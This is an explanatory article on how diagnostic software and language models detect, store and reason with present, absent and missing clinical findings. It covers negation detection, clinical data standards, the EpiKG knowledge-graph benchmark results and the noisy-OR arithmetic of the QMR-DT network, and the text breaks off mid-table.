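# Causal graphs in AI-assisted diagnosis: how present, absent and missing findings are represented and used

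## What is the difference between a present, an absent and a missing finding?

Computer-aided diagnosis uses software to work out which diseases could explain a patient's condition. Some programs keep their medical knowledge in a graph, a network of points (nodes) connected by lines (edges). One node might stand for pneumonia, another for cough, and the edge between them for the fact that pneumonia causes cough. Such a program also needs a record of the patient's findings. A finding is any fact about a patient that bears on the diagnosis: a symptom, a sign that the doctor observes, a test result, an exposure or an item of medical history.

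A finding is present if the patient is recorded as having it, absent if the patient is recorded as not having it, and missing if neither is recorded. Missing findings are also called "unmentioned" or "unobserved".

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, a collection of test cases for medical language models, include a case that runs as follows in condensed form:

> A 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in deeply. The pain does not spread. He is short of breath, with a fast heart rate and low blood oxygen. He has had a deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein). He smokes. A relative has had a collapsed lung. He has not travelled abroad in the last four weeks.

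The chest pain, breathlessness, fast heart rate, low oxygen, smoking, old clot and relative's collapsed lung are all present. Foreign travel and spreading of the pain are absent, though the second is easy to overlook because it appears in the original only as the word "nowhere" under the places the pain radiates to. Fever, a swollen leg, coughing up blood and the result of a chest X-ray are missing. A doctor would want the X-ray result quickly, because the possible diagnoses include a collapsed lung and a clot in the arteries of the lung (a pulmonary embolism).

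Chen and colleagues use the same three labels in ECR-Agent, a diagnostic program that they built alongside the test cases. They instruct the language model to label a finding "absent" only where the text contains an explicit "no", "denies" or "without", so that a finding the text doesn't mention is not labeled absent.

The distinction is much older than language models. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation* (Shwe and Cooper, 2013), a paper from about 1990 that went online in 2013, describes QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of a large internal medicine knowledge base with 534 diseases and 4,040 findings. Each finding in QMR-DT is observed to be present, observed to be absent, or unobserved (missing). Shwe and Cooper tried it on two difficult published cases, one with 51 present and 2 absent findings, the other with 50 present and 24 absent. Although these write-ups were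 unusually full, more than 98% of the findings were missing in each case, so a program that handles missing findings badly will do so thousands of times per patient.

### Why findings go missing

A finding can be missing from a record for many reasons. HL7, a standards organisation for health data, publishes codes that software can use to record why a field is empty. *DataAbsentReason* (2025) lists 15, with separate codes for a question nobody asked, a question whose answer the patient did not know, a question the patient declined to answer, a test nobody performed and information withheld for privacy reasons. The young man's X-ray could be missing because nobody took one. His record might not show whether he has had a fever because he owns no thermometer and told the doctor he wasn't sure.

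No code covers the common situation in which the doctor asks a question, the patient answers, and the doctor does not record the answer. A code would probably not help, because the doctor who left out the answer would also have to enter the code.

Doctors deliberately leave some negative findings out of their notes. In *What is important to the GP in recognizing acute appendicitis in children*, Blok, Berger and colleagues (2023) asked a panel of Dutch family doctors what they should ask about and what they should write down for a hypothetical child with suspected appendicitis. Over three rounds, 22 doctors settled on a list of 66 features, of which only 20 needed a written entry when the finding was negative. They agreed that a doctor should ask about vomiting, and unanimously that a doctor should record it if the child had vomited, but they did not reach agreement on recording that the child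 had not. By contrast, 96% wanted the absence of fever recorded. A note that doesn't mention vomiting may therefore come from a consultation in which the doctor asked about it and learned that the child had not vomited.

Doctors' notes also leave out some symptoms that patients say they have. *Agreement between patient's description of abdominal symptoms of possible upper gastrointestinal cancer* (Hardy, Usher-Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared video recordings of 28 British consultations with the doctors' notes. The notes matched what the patient had described in 43 instances and left something out or differed from it in 67. Doctors almost always wrote down "pain" but often left out "discomfort". The sample is small, but *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test* reports a larger gap of the same kind among English patients offered a stool test for possible bowel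 cancer. The patients reported a median of five symptoms each, and their doctors recorded a median of one. Some of the unrecorded symptoms may never have come up in the consultation.

A program that reads the record afterwards usually cannot tell these situations apart. *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support* describes a rule-based program for children whose sight problems originate in the brain. The program turns an abnormal result into a positive fact, keeps a documented normal result separately where a rule needs it, and creates no fact for an examination without a result. Its developers did not guess why an entry was blank, because the source table did not reliably distinguish examinations that were not performed from results that were unavailable or unreliable.

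Data formats make the distinction in different ways. The Phenopacket Schema, a format for exchanging patient descriptions, has a *PhenotypicFeature* element with a field called "excluded", which a user sets when someone looked for the feature and did not find it. A feature listed without that mark is present, and an unlisted feature is missing. For patient summaries shared between countries, HL7's *Absent and Unknown Data* defined one code for "No known allergies" and another for "No information about allergies". Merging the two could lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin to a patient whose allergies nobody had recorded. HL7 has since replaced these codes with ones from a general clinical vocabulary, but its *Empty Sections and Missing Data* keeps the distinction.

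An explicit "no" in a note can also be unreliable. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, sent observers with audio recorders into 180 emergency-room encounters with nine trainee physicians. They compared the recordings with several parts of the notes, including the review of systems, which lists symptoms by body system. The physicians typically documented 14 systems, and the recordings typically supported five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the documented systems. Much of the excess came from a stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative, but excluding it raises the figure only to 54.2%. The study checked whether a body system came up at all, so it does not give an error rate for individual negatives. Its results do make it likely that some denials were recorded for symptoms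 nobody asked about, and a program that reads the note will still mark those symptoms as absent.

### What each state does to a diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings, together with the work of telling them apart. Each disease on the list has a prior probability, which is its probability before new evidence is considered. For example, *Likelihood ratios*, a tutorial for eye doctors, gives a prior probability of about 2.5% for the most common form of glaucoma in a patient over 40 who walks into a general eye clinic in southern India, before anyone has taken a history. The posterior probability is the disease's probability after the evidence is considered, and it becomes the prior for the next finding.

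The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis and a ratio below 1 favours the second. A ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

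In an invented example, a patient has either disease D or disease E, never both, and the two are equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A finding occurs in 80% of patients with D and 20% of patients with E.

| State of the finding | Likelihood ratio, D against E | Probability of D | Probability of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Absent | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
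| Missing, with uninformative silence | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The last row assumes that a note is just as likely to omit the finding when the patient has D as when the patient has E, which makes a missing finding uninformative. If doctors record the finding more readily when it is present than when it is absent, as the Dutch panel would with vomiting, a missing finding is some evidence of absence, and the probability of D is between 20% and 50%.

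A program that treats a missing finding as absent reports a 20% probability of D when the evidence supports 50%, and a program that ignores an explicit "no" makes the reverse error. These errors compound across findings. Suppose three such findings are missing and are independent of one another given whether the patient has D. Treating all three as absent multiplies the odds of D by 1/64, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 1.5% without any evidence. If the patient had explicitly denied all three, ignoring those answers would leave the probability at 50% when it should be about 1.5%.

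Real findings seldom have symmetrical numbers like the example's 4 for a "yes" and a quarter for a "no". *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) describes a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in 72% of men with the disease and negative in 93% of men without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 10.3, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.3. For an 80-year-old man with a prior probability of 80%, a positive result raises the probability to 98% and a negative one lowers it to 55%. A graph that stores only how strongly a finding supports a disease is therefore incomplete, because the weight of the "no" is a separate number.

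Both errors occur in practice. Researchers who use health records often search for a diagnosis code and label the patient as free of the condition if they find none. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* calls the result "hidden missingness", because the label "absent" then includes conditions that nobody investigated. It distinguishes a "strong no", which is based on good information, from a "weak no". In one of its comparisons, a search of all earlier records found a history of chest pain in 22% of the 79,354 patients in a diabetes study, while a search of only the previous two years found it in 15%. The shorter search moved about 5,000 people from present to absent without any change in their health.

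The opposite error appears in doctors' own estimates. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* calculated likelihood ratios from the probabilities that practitioners gave before and after a test result. For a negative mammogram, the median ratio was 1.0, as though the result carried no information. The ratio based on research evidence is between 0.05 and 0.24. If a woman's prior probability of breast cancer is, say, 10%, a ratio in that range lowers it to between 0.6% and 2.6%, while a ratio of 1.0 leaves it at 10%. The same practitioners judged a negative urine culture correctly, so they don't make this error with all negative results.

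### Patient facts and disease knowledge

The graphs in diagnostic programs of this kind have two parts. One holds the facts about a single patient, with each finding labeled present, absent or missing. The other, the disease graph, holds general knowledge, such as which findings to expect with a pulmonary embolism and which would suggest a collapsed lung instead. Findings in the disease graph aren't labeled present or absent because it doesn't describe a particular patient.

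A program can detect a missing finding only by comparing a patient's note with the disease graph. The note does not list what it leaves out, and such a list would be endless, but the graph shows which findings are relevant. If the graph links a collapsed lung to a characteristic X-ray finding, for example, the program can check the note for an X-ray, find none, and store that gap as a fact about the record.

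Authors often use "knowledge graph" and "causal graph" loosely, but the terms have different meanings. A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes and labelled edges, and the labels can express any relation. For example, pneumonia *is a kind of* lung disease, an antibiotic *treats* it, and cough *occurs in* it. In a causal graph, every edge has a direction, and an arrow from A to B represents the claim that A causes B. QMR-DT is an example, with 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. Shwe and Cooper state that these arrows follow the causal direction they assumed.

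The direction of an edge matters in practice when someone intervenes. Paracetamol brings down a fever but doesn't treat the infection, whereas curing the infection also ends the fever. An arrow from infection to fever captures this, but an edge labelled "associated with" does not, because it reads the same in both directions. The right direction is sometimes hard to settle. For example, the young man's old clot raises the risk of a pulmonary embolism and is not an effect of one, so its arrow ought to run towards the disease. QMR-DT simplified this by treating all findings as manifestations of disease.

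Some recent systems have a language-model agent handle the graph. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. In an agent, the model also plans steps, calls tools such as a search engine, and acts on the results. ECR-Agent, for example, queries PubMed (an index of biomedical papers) and OpenTargets (a database on diseases and possible drug targets), and adds what it finds to a graph for the patient.

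Causal graphs are appealing partly because people can inspect them. A language model's fluent explanation of a diagnosis may not reveal that the model overlooked the old clot. With a graph, a doctor can look for the clot's node, check its label against the note, and dispute a particular edge. Chen and colleagues describe the explicit causal graph as the core of ECR-Agent's interpretability. But the graph may not have determined the answer, because a language model makes the final choice and can also use its own first guess and a set of similar past cases.

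## How are the three states read from a clinical note and kept in a graph?

Assertion detection means working out how a text mentions a finding. A note may mention chest pain because the patient has it, the patient denies it, the patient's father had it, or the doctor wants the patient to come back if it starts. The finding's assertion status is the label that records which of these applies.

Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, gives an example that packs several of these into one sentence. A patient denies chest pain, a sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) if the patient's blood lipids remain high. A program can turn the sentence into graph entries in four steps:

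1. Find the medical terms: chest pain, heart attack, statin, high lipids.
2. Give each term an assertion status, using the words around it.
3. Replace each term with a standard code, so that "MI" and "heart attack" lead to the same node.
4. Write the coded findings into the patient's graph together with their status.

The second step should produce this:

| Term | Deciding words | Status | What follows for the patient |
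|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | "denies" | Absent | No chest pain |
| Heart attack | "sister had" | About a relative | A family history of early heart attack |
| Statin | "will consider", "if" | Hypothetical | A treatment that may start later |
| High lipids | "remain" | Present | Lipids are high now |

The lipids are the hardest of the four findings to read, because the phrase follows an "if" and only the word "remain" implies that they are already high. The sister's heart attack is easier to read, but it can easily be recorded in the wrong place. It counts as family history, and whether the patient has had a heart attack is still missing.

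### Trigger words and their scope

NegEx, a method from 2001, detects negation with lists of phrases. ConText extends it to detect when a finding occurred and whom it concerns. According to *ContextD*, a Dutch adaptation, ConText starts by assuming that every finding is not negated, recent and the patient's own. It then searches the sentence for trigger phrases and changes an assumption if the finding lies within a trigger's scope. The scope of "no signs of" runs forward to the end of the sentence, while that of "ruled out" runs backward to the beginning.

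Two more lists correct the most common mistakes. One contains termination triggers, which end a negation's scope early. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* gives the example "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists", in which "but" keeps the pneumonia from being negated. The other contains pseudo-triggers, phrases such as "not only" that include a negative word but don't negate anything.

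In Stinard's sentence, the scope of "denies" would cover the heart attack, the statin and the lipids as well as the chest pain, unless a termination trigger ended it. Adding the comma to the list of termination triggers would fix this sentence, but the rules would then miss that cough and chest pain are also denied in "denies fever, cough, chest pain". Developers of such rules spend much of their time on conflicts like this.

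The program records a finding as present unless the doctor negates it with a phrase on the list. Stinard cites published figures for NegEx of 94.5% precision (the share of its "negated" labels that were right) and 77.8% recall (the share of negated findings that it caught). The other 22% of negated findings would enter a graph as present. ECR-Agent's instructions give a language model a similar short list of negative words.

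### The six i2b2 classes and current scores

In 2010 the American research programme i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) ran a public competition in which programs labelled the medical problems in hospital notes. Researchers still use its test set, which contains 12,592 problems according to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*. The programs did not have to label treatments, so the statin in Stinard's sentence would not have received a label.

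In *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025), Kocaman, Gul and colleagues tested several methods on this set. Two methods used language models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples. These were BioBERT, a small model for biomedical text, and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given only written instructions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and have a maximum of 1.

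| Class | Example | Test cases | BioBERT | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "the patient became hypoxic" (low in oxygen) | 8,622 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.937 |
| Absent | "no evidence of diarrhea" | 2,594 | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.891 |
| Possible | a small stroke, "likely embolic" | 652 | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.692 |
| Hypothetical | a painkiller to take if pain occurs | 445 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.677 |
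| Conditional | short of breath "with one flight of stairs" | 148 | 0.590 | – | – |
| Someone else's | a mother's heart attack in her 50s | 131 | 0.913 | 0.943 | 0.805 |

The fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.962 overall, but 89% of the test cases are present or absent, so its weaker results on the small classes have little effect on the average. The model also had no separate "conditional" class. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells software of this kind. The dataset's terms forbid sharing it with cloud services, so they had to disguise the notes before sending them to GPT-4o, which may have lowered GPT-4o's score.

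The six classes do not map neatly onto three states. When a note describes a finding as hypothetical or as someone else's, the patient's own state for that finding is still missing. A conditional finding is usually present in a narrower form. For example, a man who gets short of breath on the stairs has breathlessness on exertion. "Possible" does not fit naturally into any of the three states, and systems that force it into one differ in which they choose.

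Newer general models have narrowed the gap. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital, using 12 alert terms such as "fracture" and "tumor". Small models similar to BioBERT, fine-tuned on 4,200 labelled reports, reached F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985. GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.974 with only ten examples in its prompt and cost about two cents per report. Two cheaper models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus, scored 0.957 and 0.950.

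These scores are for a label broader than "absent". Weng and colleagues wanted to stop false alerts, so they put explicit negatives in the same class as findings the radiologist couldn't assess, for example because the patient had moved during the scan. That makes sense for alerts, but in a diagnostic graph it would record a fracture as absent even when nobody could check for one.

Strong models still make mistakes about time and uncertainty. *MedicalBench* (2026) describes a note in which a heart attack "cannot be excluded", though another heart condition was more likely. GPT-5 took the note as evidence of an old heart attack, citing the words "myocardial infarction". The heart attack was only a possibility, and it would have been a recent one.

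Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about the labels. In *A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms*, eight experts reviewed findings that a program had extracted from children's clinical notes. Their agreement was 0.96 (1 is perfect) when they chose between present and absent, but 0.623 across all five labels. If the experts who set the right answers disagree this often, no program can score much better than that on the finer labels.

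The developers then tried two ways of reducing the labels to present and absent. The first counted everything other than "present" as absent, and the second discarded findings with any label other than those two. Discarding was much more accurate, but it lost half the findings, including 829 that the experts had judged present. *Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (2025) used the first method and trained its models to give absent, hypothetical and uncertain findings the same negative label, so "come back if you develop chest pain" counts the same as "denies chest pain".

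### Labels for missing findings

None of the six i2b2 classes means "missing", because the 2010 task started from problems that people had already marked in the text. To report a finding as missing, a program needs a list of findings to check the note against, which a disease graph can provide.

*Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* describes an earlier i2b2 competition, held in 2008, that used a list of conditions made up of obesity and the diseases that accompany it. The four labels were Present, Absent, Questionable and Unmentioned. *PrecLLM* uses a similar scheme with a language model, which answers "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" for each note. The program then takes a majority vote between the "Yes" and "No" notes. If the vote is tied, or if every note is "Unknown", the patient is labelled "Undecided". That label therefore covers both patients whose notes contradict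 each other and patients whose notes never mention the condition, although a doctor would follow up the two cases differently.

Many projects have no separate label for findings that a note doesn't mention. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) had 46 models check 380 notes for 29 conditions, with "yes" and "no" as the only answers. A "no" for diabetes could mean that the note ruled it out or didn't mention it. Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1 score, 72.5%, although all the models tested are now old.

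Models can also tend towards "absent" without being instructed to. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* compared Llama 3.3 70B before and after fine-tuning on patients' notes. The original model defaulted to "absent" for rare symptoms such as rash. Fine-tuning raised overall F1 from 0.75 to 0.92, with the largest gains on rare symptoms.

### Why absence needs more evidence than presence

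A program that reads every sentence correctly must still decide how many sentences are enough to establish that a finding is absent. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in 382 dialogues about depression. Their main analysis covers 2,744 pairs, each made up of one participant and one symptom, such as sleep disturbance. For each pair, they asked whether the dialogue contained enough evidence to decide if the participant had the symptom.

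Xu and colleagues counted a statement as evidence only if it was about the participant, fell within the period that the depression questionnaire covers, and bore on the relevant part of the symptom, and if the speaker did not take it back. In their example about sleep, "My mother can't sleep at all" fails because it is about someone else, and bad insomnia in college fails because it was too long ago. A remark about sleeping badly this week passes until the speaker adds that they meant last month, which leaves no evidence. Xu and colleagues label this result ABSENT, meaning that the evidence is absent, but in the three-state scheme the symptom is missing.

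The asymmetry comes from symptoms with several components. Suppose that sleep disturbance means trouble falling asleep (A), waking in the night (B) or waking too early (C). Then:

present = A or B or C

absent = (not A) and (not B) and (not C)

The finding is present if any one of its three components is, so a "no" to one component leaves the other two open. If interviewers asked about each component half the time, independently of the others, they would cover all three in only one interview in eight. A patient who says "I fall asleep easily" has ruled out only A, and a careful program should record only A as absent.

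In the study, 17.1% of the pairs had sufficient evidence of presence, and none had sufficient evidence of absence. The share with sufficient evidence was 74.1% for pairs from Chinese psychiatric interviews but 1.9% for those from a set of English interviews, so the overall figure depends heavily on the type of interview. Language models judged the evidence, and different ways of combining their judgments changed 13% of the labels. The zero for absence is therefore not a precise estimate, though the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on who judges the evidence.

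This makes it hard to tell from accuracy figures whether a model confuses absent findings with missing ones. Xu and colleagues also had three models predict the symptoms for 87 of the pairs and compared the predictions with the participants' questionnaire scores. Depending on the model and the instructions, between 69.2% and 96.9% of the correct predictions lacked sufficient support in the dialogue. For example, a prediction of "no sleep disturbance" can be counted as correct even if nobody mentioned sleep in the interview.

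### Open-world and closed-world readings

Anyone using the graph has to decide how to treat a fact that isn't in it. Under a closed-world reading, the fact is false. Under an open-world reading, it is unknown. The closed-world reading suits a flight's passenger list, because a person who isn't on the list has no seat, but a patient's symptoms need the open-world reading, because no note covers them all. One graph can use both readings. For example, a hospital's record of the drugs it gave during a stay may be complete enough to treat as closed, while the same patient's symptoms remain open.

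The right way to read a note that doesn't mention a finding also depends on the question. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* describes a system in which a language model checks whether notes meet set conditions. One condition is a documented heart attack, and the expected result is "not met" if the note has no information about one. That is the right answer to "Does the note document a heart attack?", because the whole note is available to check, but it would be the wrong answer to "Has the patient had a heart attack?" Errors arise when one program answers the first question and another uses the result as a fact about the patient.

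### Three ways to store a negative

When a program correctly identifies that a patient denies chest pain, it can store a link to chest pain with the status "absent", use a separate type of edge that means "does not have", or store nothing. The choice matters most when a later program retrieves all the findings linked to the patient, or all those the patient "has", without checking for absence.

| Method | Entry for "denies chest pain" | Likely error by a careless program | Entry if chest pain is missing |
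|---|---|---|---|
| Status label | Patient – chest pain, status "absent" | Reads chest pain as present | None |
| Separate edge type | Patient – *does not have* – chest pain | Overlooks the denial if it searches only for *has* | None |
| No edge | None | Cannot recover the denial | None |

Status labels are the easiest to extend, because a new status needs only a new value. However, a program that ignores the label will read an absent finding as present. Separate edge types are safer, because a search for *has* will at worst treat an absent finding as missing, but they become harder to manage as the number of statuses grows. Stinard's system, EpiKG, stores the status as a label on the edge. Combining its 24 edge types with its seven statuses would produce up to 168 types.

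Marking absence with a separate edge is only safe if a finding without that edge doesn't count as present. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* describes a scheme for French notes in which annotators mark "pas de douleur" (no pain) by linking "pas de" to "douleur" with a Negation relation. Most findings that a patient has carry no such mark, so the developers treat unmarked findings as probably present. If an annotator forgets the Negation link, the pain is wrongly treated as present.

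The simplest way to handle absent findings is not to store them, but this loses the most information. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* describes a Japanese system that checks each finding against 23 negation patterns and removes the negated ones before researchers receive the data. The researchers get few false positives, but they can't tell a symptom that a patient denied from one that nobody mentioned.

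### What the clinical data standards keep

Diagnostic graphs often take their findings from hospital databases, so they inherit whatever the database format preserves. Four widely used standards differ considerably:

| Standard | Purpose | An absent finding | A missing finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR | Exchanging health records | A condition with the verificationStatus "refuted", or an observation with a negative value | No entry, or an observation with a dataAbsentReason code |
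| SNOMED CT | Coding clinical terms | A code that combines the finding with the context "known absent" | Usually no code |
| OMOP | Research across many hospitals | No row in the main table of conditions | No row in that table |
| Phenopackets | Describing patients, often with rare diseases | A feature marked "excluded" | Feature not listed |

FHIR, another HL7 standard, can express the most distinctions. Its verificationStatus field also has values for provisional conditions, and its dataAbsentReason codes cover unasked questions, declined answers and other reasons for missing data. A sister's heart attack goes into a separate type of entry for family history. This flexibility lets two hospitals record the same "no" in different places, so a program has to check all of them.

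OMOP's main table of conditions leaves out negated ones, as Stinard points out, so a graph built from that table alone has no absent conditions. OMOP also has a table for findings that software extracts from notes, with a yes-or-no field for whether the patient has or had the condition. The field is "no" both for a negated condition and for a relative's condition. In the example sentence, the denied chest pain and the sister's heart attack would both get a "no", even though the sentence gives no information about whether the patient has had a heart attack.

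### EpiKG and the ClinicalBench test

EpiKG was designed to avoid these losses. It attaches an assertion status to every fact in a patient's graph and passes it to the language model that answers questions about the patient. It uses 122 trigger patterns to assign one of seven labels, which are the six i2b2 classes plus "historical", for facts such as "former smoker". In a check of 189 findings, 89.4% of the labels were right, and the F1 for absent findings was 0.970. Only half of the "possible" labels were right, mostly because the program treated words such as "likely" as signs of doubt when a physician read the finding as present.

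For the 43 patients in Stinard's test, the graph holds 3,943 edges to clinical facts. Of these, 618 (15.7%) are something other than present: 442 absent, 94 possible, 71 historical, 8 conditional and 3 hypothetical. A program without labels would have to treat all the edges alike. Its best strategy would be to assume the most common status, so the highest accuracy it could reach is the share of edges with that status:

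ceiling = max p(s), over all statuses s

Here the ceiling is 84.3%, the share of edges that are present. Stinard's formula, one minus the share that isn't present, gives the same result when "present" is the most common status, but its ceiling is too low for findings that doctors mostly record as negative. If eight of ten mentions of a symptom are denials, a program that always assumes "absent" is right 80% of the time, but the formula's ceiling is at most 20%. A language model that also sees the original notes can exceed either ceiling, because the word "denies" is still in the text.

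Stinard then used 400 questions about the 43 patients to test whether the labels help. The patients' records come from MIMIC-IV, a research collection from a Boston hospital. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, answered the questions when given different kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for four of the nine question types. "Sequence" questions ask what happened first, and "historical" questions ask about past conditions.

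| What the model received | All questions | Negation | Current state | Sequence | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patient record | 21.8 | 44.5 | 26.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Passages found by text search | 52.0 | 71.8 | 32.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| Graph and passages, no labels | 50.0 | 66.4 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 42.0 |
| The same, with labels | 46.2 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| The same, with labels and routing | 60.2 | 75.5 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
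| All the patient's notes | 59.2 | 85.5 | 18.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |

Adding the labels lowered overall accuracy from 50.0% to 46.2%. The model corrected 80 wrong answers but got 95 questions wrong that it had previously got right, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points on negation questions but fell by 45 on sequence questions and 30 on historical questions. In Stinard's examples of the losses, the model took "history of depression" to mean that the depression was over, or listed assertion labels when the question asked for an order of events. EpiKG introduced the labels and its information about time together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

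Routing means choosing what to retrieve based on the type of question, which EpiKG infers from keywords. For questions about the patient's current state, it keeps only facts marked as current. For questions about changes, it compares findings from two hospital admissions. For historical questions, it selects past facts and marks a condition as "resolved" if it appears in an earlier admission but not in the latest one. This last rule is a closed-world reading because it treats a missing finding as absent. For example, a patient's diabetes would count as resolved if the notes from the latest admission, for a broken wrist, didn't mention it.

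With labels and routing, accuracy rose to 60.2%. This was clearly better than the other graph versions or text search, but the model scored 59.2% when given all the notes and no graph. The graph's main advantage over the full notes was on current-state questions. On negation questions, the labels did better without routing.

Routing may also have helped less than the table suggests. EpiKG uses its default retrieval for sequence questions with or without routing, yet accuracy on them recovered from 10% to 55%. A change in the model's instructions could explain this, because the scoring program required an ordering word such as "first" or "before". Stinard also ran a version that gave EpiKG the type of each question. Stinard reports that this did not change retrieval for negation questions, but accuracy on them rose from 75.5% to 81.8%. Differences of a few points between versions therefore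 deserve little weight.

The scoring is the weakest part of the test. A program checked the answers for keywords, often without checking their meaning. One version of EpiKG, which had no language model, answered almost every question with "No relevant knowledge graph edges found". It scored 99.1% on the negation questions because the program counted the word "No" as a negative answer. The program therefore treated a report that a finding was missing as a correct statement that it was absent. The same weakness casts doubt on the 23-point gain from labels, since a model that reads "Absent: pneumonia" is more likely to use a word that the program accepts.

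Stinard, a physician, audited 241 answer records and found that 56% of the reference answers were defective. Many of the errors came from software that had helped write the answers. For example, it interpreted "history of heart failure" as heart failure that had gone away. Eight reference answers attributed a relative's disease to the patient. None of the audited reference answers to questions about changes between admissions was fully correct. The version of EpiKG that was told the question type scored 96.7% on those questions by keyword, but Stinard audited 15 of them and found no fully correct answers.

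Stinard built both the system and the test, and founded a company that is exploring uses for the technology, so two outside physicians rated answers to 50 questions without knowing which version had produced them. Both physicians agreed the answer was correct for 12 questions when the model had no patient record and for 23 when it had EpiKG with routing (p = 0.019). The share of answers judged correct rose from 24% to 54% for the senior physician, but only from 64% to 66% for the trainee. Any system that supplies the patient's record should beat one that doesn't, and the physicians did not rate the graph without labels, so their ratings do not show whether the labels helped.

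## How does a causal network calculate with absent and unobserved findings?

In EpiKG, a language model determines how much a denied symptom should count, whereas a probabilistic causal network calculates this from stored numbers. QMR-DT, the large internal medicine network, is a good example because researchers published its formulas and tested them repeatedly. Most of their papers date from 1989 to the late 1990s, though they are now listed under the later years in which they went online.

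A group at Stanford built QMR-DT from INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program whose developers had listed the findings of each disease and rated how often each finding occurs in that disease. The network has a layer of diseases above a layer of findings. An arrow runs from each disease to every finding on its list, an average of about 76 per disease. Some findings have as many as 150 possible causes, according to Takikawa and D'Ambrosio (2013), in *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max*.

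Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, set out the assumptions behind the calculation:

- Every disease and every finding is either present or absent, with no degrees of severity.
- Diseases occur independently of one another.
- Findings are independent of one another, given the diseases that the patient has.
- Each disease acts on a finding independently of the other diseases.

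A patient can have any number of diseases at once. Shwe and colleagues knew that the assumptions are sometimes false. For example, Heckerman (2013) points out in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* that some diseases cause others. Shwe and colleagues planned to relax the assumptions that most harmed the diagnoses.

### How several diseases produce one finding

The last assumption leads to a rule called noisy-OR. Suppose a patient has two diseases that can each cause a cough. Under noisy-OR, each disease has its own independent chance of causing the cough, and the patient has no cough only if both fail to. Each arrow therefore needs a single number, the link strength q, which is the probability that the disease produces the finding on its own. A finding can also occur without any disease in the network, for example because a test gives a false positive. The leak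 probability q₀ covers these cases. The formula is:

P(finding absent | diseases) = (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

The product has one factor for the leak and one for each of the patient's diseases that can cause the finding. The probability that the finding is present is 1 minus this product.

Without such a rule, the network would need a separate probability for every combination of diseases. A finding with ten possible causes would need 1,024 probabilities, while noisy-OR needs ten plus a leak probability. Nobody could fill in the full table for a finding with 150 causes.

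### What each state does to the calculation

To find the probability of a disease, the program considers every combination of diseases the patient could have. It multiplies each combination's prior probability by the probability of the patient's findings given that combination. It then adds the results for the combinations that include the disease and divides this sum by the total for all combinations.

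An unobserved finding could be either present or absent, so the program has to allow for both:

P(present | diseases) + P(absent | diseases) = 1

The sum is 1 for every combination, so multiplying by it changes nothing, and the program can delete the finding from the network before it starts. This removes nearly all the findings in Shwe and Cooper's two cases. Deleting a finding assumes that the lack of a report gives no information about whether the finding is present, but *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013) estimates that published cases report a much larger share of the patient's positive findings than of the negative ones.

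An absent finding contributes the noisy-OR product. Each factor after the leak belongs to a single disease. The prior probability of a combination also has one factor per disease, because the diseases are independent. The program can therefore group the factors by disease and update each disease separately:

new odds of the disease = old odds × (1 − q)

The leak is the same for every combination, so it cancels out. The multiplier 1 − q is the likelihood ratio for a "no", and it depends only on how often the disease causes the finding. INTERNIST-1 rates this frequency from 1 to 5, and one of its main developers, Randolph Miller, gave the Stanford group a probability for each rating:

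| Frequency rating | Link strength q | Effect of an absent finding on the disease's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | × 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.20 | × 0.80 |
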